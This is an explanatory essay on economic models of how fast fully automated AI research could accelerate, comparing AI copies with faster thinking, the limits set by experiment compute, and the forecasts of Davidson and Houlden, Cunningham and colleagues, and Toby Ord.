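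Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain in everyone's work is accurate, research wouldn't be four times as fast, because the employees share a stock of chips. One engineer who prepares experiments four times as fast while nobody else speeds up can gain a great deal by using computing time that others leave free, but if everyone speeds up, they compete for the same chips.

With labour at one-third of the research input and compute at two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and with σ at 1, the speed-up from a fourfold gain in labour is

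4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

The gains in METR's survey, 1.4 and 2, become about 1.1 and 1.3. If thinking is a poorer substitute for experiments, with σ at 0.5, the fourfold gain gives

1 / (0.67 + 0.33/4) ≈ 1.3

None of these calculations includes crowding among researchers, which would lower the results, or better choices of experiments, which would raise them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, they say, research effort would have risen by about 9 per cent for each point on an index of AI capabilities, less than the 15 per cent they think self-sustaining acceleration requires.

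### Asking managers and randomising resources

Survey questions about the laboratory could be more informative than questions about the individual. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. The answers would give a rough estimate of σ. If doubling both would double progress and σ is 1, the factors by which progress rises when each input is doubled separately multiply to 2. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, each doubling alone multiplies progress by 1.33, and the product is only 1.78. A product below the factor for doubling both therefore suggests that research needs thinking and compute together.

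Those three questions don't cover thinking speed. A fourth could be how much more progress the same researchers would make if they thought twice as fast. A manager who gave the same answer as for twice as many researchers would be taking the headcount view, while a higher answer would mean the manager expected more from doubling speed than from doubling headcount. However, managers know from experience how hiring affects progress, but would have to guess the effect of faster thinking.

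A laboratory could avoid the guessing by running an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and measures how far each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. Ho and Whitfill propose a simpler version that randomises only the researchers' compute budgets. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

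Some readers doubt that such experiments are the best approach. One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's essay would rather study the tasks AI still can't do and what holds it back, such as its difficulty learning on the job. That would help predict when full automation will arrive, but it would help less in predicting how fast research will go afterwards, when the difference between more researchers and faster ones matters most.

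### Testing copies and speed on one problem

The NanoGPT speedrun could be used to test both ways of modelling automated research. In April, METR proposed running agents on such challenges with much larger compute budgets than anyone had publicly tried, because no one knew the shape of the cost curve at high budgets. METR's runs in July were a first step, but each used a single agent.

A tester could start groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents from the same record, let the agents in each group share their results, and give every group the same number of days and the same total number of chips for experiments. Giving larger groups more chips would mix the effect of more agents with the effect of more compute, which is the flaw in the historical estimates. If one agent makes training 1.5 per cent faster and ten make it 3 per cent faster, a tenfold workforce has doubled progress, and λ is about 0.3.

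Measuring the effect of faster thinking needs a different comparison. A tester can slow the experiments instead of building a faster model. Relative to the agent's thinking, making experiments take 50 times as long is the same as making the agent think 50 times as fast. The March record took about 85 seconds to train, so each run would have to occupy its chips for about 71 minutes. If the agent then progresses at a fifth of its normal pace, the result implies a tenfold gain from thinking 50 times as fast (50 × 1/5).

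Both tests would have to account for agents that were trained on some of the answers. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found that their training data had included later solutions. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but other agents may already have found the easy improvements. A developer may also have trained its model on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it has done so.

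A good result on the NanoGPT speedrun would still leave the largest systems untested. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters and trains in under two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas in a day. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether a new method works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

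## From a first speed-up to continued acceleration

After automation, the pace of progress depends on what the new workforce discovers. A better method can let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, make each copy think faster, or produce a more capable researcher. The improved workforce then finds the next method sooner. Progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

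### The condition on λ and β

The simplest way to compare the two is to treat every gain as extra copies. If research effort is proportional to the quality of methods, so that E = kA, the law of motion becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ

and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Modellers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r is above 1. The ratio is the number of times A doubles when accumulated research doubles. At r = 1.4, a laboratory that doubles its accumulated research gets 1.4 doublings of A, and so of its workforce, which is more than it needs to maintain its growth rate. At r = 0.7 it gets less than it needs, and growth slows.

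Chan and colleagues use this condition to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They start from the published estimates for three fields of AI, where r is between 1.2 and 1.9, and take the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They round this up to nine doublings and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The total is

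4.5 · (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation leaves out the first speed-up. It starts on the day of full automation, but the first doubling takes as long as it does today, as if millions of AI researchers had initially made no difference. If automation immediately made research five times as fast, the same nine doublings would take about three and a half months and end at 50 times today's pace. The first speed-up shortens every later doubling by the same factor, so whether AI systems count as more researchers or as faster ones affects the whole forecast.

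The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. The historical data mainly fix the ratio. Halving both λ and β would leave the ratio unchanged but halve the difference, to 0.195. A would then have to double 17 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold, and the calculation would give 32 months instead of 17 months.

The calculation also leaves out limits on compute, and this omission matters more. If experiment compute stays fixed and labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, λ falls to about 0.47 while β stays at 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 46 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows from the start.

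The series also can't continue for long. If every doubling took 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would all be over within about 19 months, less than two months after the pace had risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Putting part of each gain into speed

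A laboratory may be able to use some of its efficiency gains to make its copies think faster. Suppose it puts a share θ of each gain into speed and the rest into copies. As A rises, thinking speed s grows as A^θ and the number of copies N as A^(1−θ). On the thinking-time view, the labour input s·N^λ then grows as

A^(θ + λ(1−θ))

and progress accelerates if

θ + λ(1−θ) > β

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.4 for a laboratory that puts everything into copies, so progress slows. An even split raises it to 0.7, and progress accelerates. The threshold is θ = (β − λ)/(1 − λ) = 1/3. The table follows four laboratories until A has risen 1,000-fold.

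| Share of each gain put into speed | Increase in thinking speed | Increase in copies | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1,000-fold | 0.25 times |
| 1/3 | 10-fold | 100-fold | Unchanged |
| 1/2 | 32-fold | 32-fold | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | None | 16 times |

A modeller who converted speed into headcount would get 0.25 in every row, because (N·s)^λ rises only as A^0.4 no matter how the laboratory splits its gains. The two ways of counting can therefore lead to different conclusions about both the size of the first speed-up and whether there is an explosion.

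These illustrative figures assume that experiments keep up with the thinking, so researchers who think twice as fast make progress twice as fast. Slow experiments would lower the exponent on thinking speed, which was 0.6 in the research cycle with six days of thinking and a four-day run. With that exponent, the left-hand side would reach only 0.6 even if the laboratory put every gain into speed. This equals β, so growth would hold steady rather than accelerate.

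Thinking speed also can't keep rising forever, because a model's computations have to run in sequence. Many efficiency gains reduce the amount of computation without shortening that sequence. A smaller network can have fewer steps, but it still needs some, and each takes time.

Once speed stops rising, all further gains go into copies, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β. If a laboratory that splits its gains evenly can only double its thinking speed, it reaches that limit when A has risen fourfold and the growth rate is 15 per cent above its starting level. Growth then slows, returning to its starting rate when A has risen eightfold. If speed could rise tenfold, growth would peak at 1.6 times its starting rate and return to that rate only after a 1,000-fold rise in A. A limit on speed therefore ends the acceleration in this example, but the laboratory may have made a great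 deal of progress by then.

Greenblatt has guessed that a million-fold increase in effective training compute would give a laboratory 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. Leaving capability aside, speed accounts for about a sixth of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, half the share required for continued acceleration in the example. Unless the extra capability makes up the difference, a laboratory with these values of λ and β would not keep accelerating.

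### A simulation that starts with 900 times the thinking

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) covers both the first speed-up and what follows it. The simulation begins when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much thinking, but its stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then provides more research labour, which improves the software further.

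They draw three main inputs at random, giving equal weight to equal proportional changes:

| Input | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible further improvement in software, in factors of ten | 6 | About 10 | 16 |

For the first speed-up, they compare surveys of researchers, AI 2027's estimates and a simple formula that treats the number of researchers and their thinking speed differently. The formula gives thinking and experiments equal weight with σ = 1, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because λ = 0.6 lowers the exponent to 0.3. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Counting all the thinking as headcount would instead give 900^0.3, or 7.7. Their middle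 value of 8 is close to this, but they chose it because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

After the first day, Davidson and Houlden convert every later gain into copies. If an improvement in ability or speed helps as much as doubling the number of copies, they count it as one doubling of software. This doesn't undervalue speed if the conversion rate is right. With their exponents of 0.5 and 0.3, a doubling of speed should count as about 1.7 doublings of copies. But someone has to estimate that rate, and the result depends heavily on it.

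Their estimate of r starts from 1.4, the value estimated for computer vision. They double it because a more efficient training method also produces a more able system, and raise it again, to 4, for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute will no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger hardware on which to discover new methods, and to 1.2 because returns probably get worse over time. They base the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down after automation.

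In the simulation, r also falls with every doubling of software and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. The amount of improvement possible is the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns. They then add several more factors of ten for ways a machine could learn better than a person, such as from more data or better teaching.

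They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten would. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both software and computing power improving. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements.

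With every input at its middle value, the model's equations give almost exactly three years of progress in the first year. Nearly all of this comes from the first speed-up of 8, and very little from the loop. The pace peaks after about seven doublings of software, only 15 per cent above its starting level, and is back at that level after 13. An r of 1.2 produces so little acceleration because the exponent on research labour, 0.3, is just 0.05 higher than the corresponding β of 0.25. In the 17-month calculation, r is only slightly higher, but the difference between the exponent and β is 0.39.

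In the same equations, counting researchers gives a first speed-up of 7.7, which leads to about 3.0 years of progress in the first year. Treating speed differently raises the first speed-up to 15, but raises first-year progress only to about 3.6 years. The advantage is larger over the first few months, but most of it is gone by the end of the year because the faster start brings the laboratory sooner to the point where improvements are hard to find.

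Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and that reaching 30 times the current pace would require a completely new approach to AI.

### Measuring the loop link by link

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to say whether better AI amounts to more researchers, faster ones or abler ones. They follow a small improvement in methods around the loop and multiply the elasticities of the three links. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

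return to research × research effort gained from abler AI × AI ability gained from better methods > 1

The return to research is again the ratio r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because methods have improved about threefold a year while research inputs have also grown about threefold. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has raised a model's score by roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that better methods have the same effect.

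They have almost no direct evidence on the middle link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. With the other two links at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

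For the current value, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. They take the productivity gain from AI to have been near zero then and fourfold more recently, going by a survey of Anthropic's staff. That gives

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent per point. On these figures the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

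Both numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The 15 per cent threshold depends on how fast methods have been improving, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold. At tenfold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the current value. At 2.5-fold, an estimate for the largest models, the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. The threshold also depends on the assumption that better methods and more compute have interchangeable effects on ability. If many methods work well only at large scale, better methods would add less once compute stopped growing, and the threshold would be higher.

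The 9 per cent could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and Anthropic's staff reported it for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points refer to different systems. With labour at a third of the research input, a fourfold gain for staff also comes to only about 3 per cent per point. The 9 per cent could be too low because the calculation averages over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent value would be 17 per cent and the loop would already have passed the threshold.

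A second route to the middle link does convert ability into copies. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference suggests that one extra point on the index is worth 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. To get the effect on research as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues multiply that figure by inference's share of research spending. No laboratory publishes that share, but if it were a fifth, each point would add 3 to 6 per cent. For each point to add 15 per cent, inference would have to take up about half of research spending if a point is worth 30 per cent more compute, and practically all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent more. Spending on inference should rise as AI researchers replace human ones, which would strengthen the loop even if each new model were no bigger an advance than the last.

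Passing the threshold would not guarantee that acceleration lasts. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing power, and AI can reduce the computing power needed for only one of them. Progress may be very fast at first, but total efficiency can't more than double until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, especially in work where it is easy to check whether a change helped.

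### Cheaper copies and abler copies

In the headcount model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Its model therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and research requires all of them.

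Better AI helps in two ways. Greater efficiency gives the laboratory more research labour from the same chips, but only on tasks that AI can already do. As that labour becomes abundant, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Greater capability lets AI take over more of those tasks, but a fixed number of copies must then be spread across all the automated work. Unless the copies come to need less compute, the AI workforce is fully occupied and cannot grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

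Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the pace. The paper gives each its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, this is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research workforce:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The paper estimates from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Slightly under half of the horizon's growth comes from software, and the resulting capability ratio is 3.45.

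Both ratios are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, but that figure describes the spread of published estimates and is not a forecast. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than everything else in the model combined.

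With the efficiency ratio so close to 1, the treatment of speed could decide the outcome. The model measures AI labour in researcher-equivalents, so it makes no difference whether an efficiency gain produces more copies or faster ones. On the thinking-time view, putting a share θ into speed multiplies the efficiency ratio by

θ/λ + 1 − θ

If a sixth of each gain goes into speed and λ is 0.4, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.25, from 1.07 to 1.34. As before, the increase would last only while the copies could keep getting faster and the experiments could keep up.

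The paper leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look more likely than it would be if laboratories ran short of chips for experiments. It also treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient system. This makes an explosion look less likely, because the model can't represent one that comes from superhuman judgement. The model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people.

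### The time between rounds

All these models treat the loop as continuous, so a discovery helps the researchers as soon as they make it. In practice, a laboratory often has to train a new system before the discovery helps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares this to the feedback when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step can last months.

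Ord shows that A can't become infinite at a definite date if the time between rounds of improvement is fixed, whereas in the continuous model it does so for any r above 1. However large each improvement is, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last.

For A to become infinite, the rounds must shorten fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. But if they last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. Ord also warns against using the doubling time in place of the time between rounds, because the doubling time can fall towards zero while the time between rounds stays the same.

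He credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with an early example, from 1985, that relies entirely on thinking speed. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years their speed would be infinite. More copies wouldn't have the same effect if every round included a wait of fixed length, because they could make the improvement in each round larger but couldn't shorten the wait.

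Suppose that λ is still 1.40 and β is 1.01, but that better methods reach the AI researchers only when a new system finishes training, once every three months. The pace is then nearly nine times today's after two years, and it passes ten times when the next system arrives in month 27, rather than in month 17 as calculated earlier. In this example, Ord's argument implies that the acceleration comes ten months later and that the pace can't become infinite, but the pace still rises a great deal.

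Laboratories have some ways to shorten the wait. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, but that a laboratory can keep improving an existing model after its main run. Some efficiency gains, such as better code for running the model, need no new training. A laboratory can also use a more efficient training method to finish the next run sooner, but the model then gains less ability than it would from a full-length run. In one variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden use part of the software gains to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusion stays the same.

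Ord expects the time between rounds to reach a minimum. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His mathematics supports a narrower claim, because it allows faster-than-exponential growth for as long as each round brings a large enough improvement. The size of those improvements is an empirical question, and it depends on the same uncertain values of λ, β and σ as the continuous models do.
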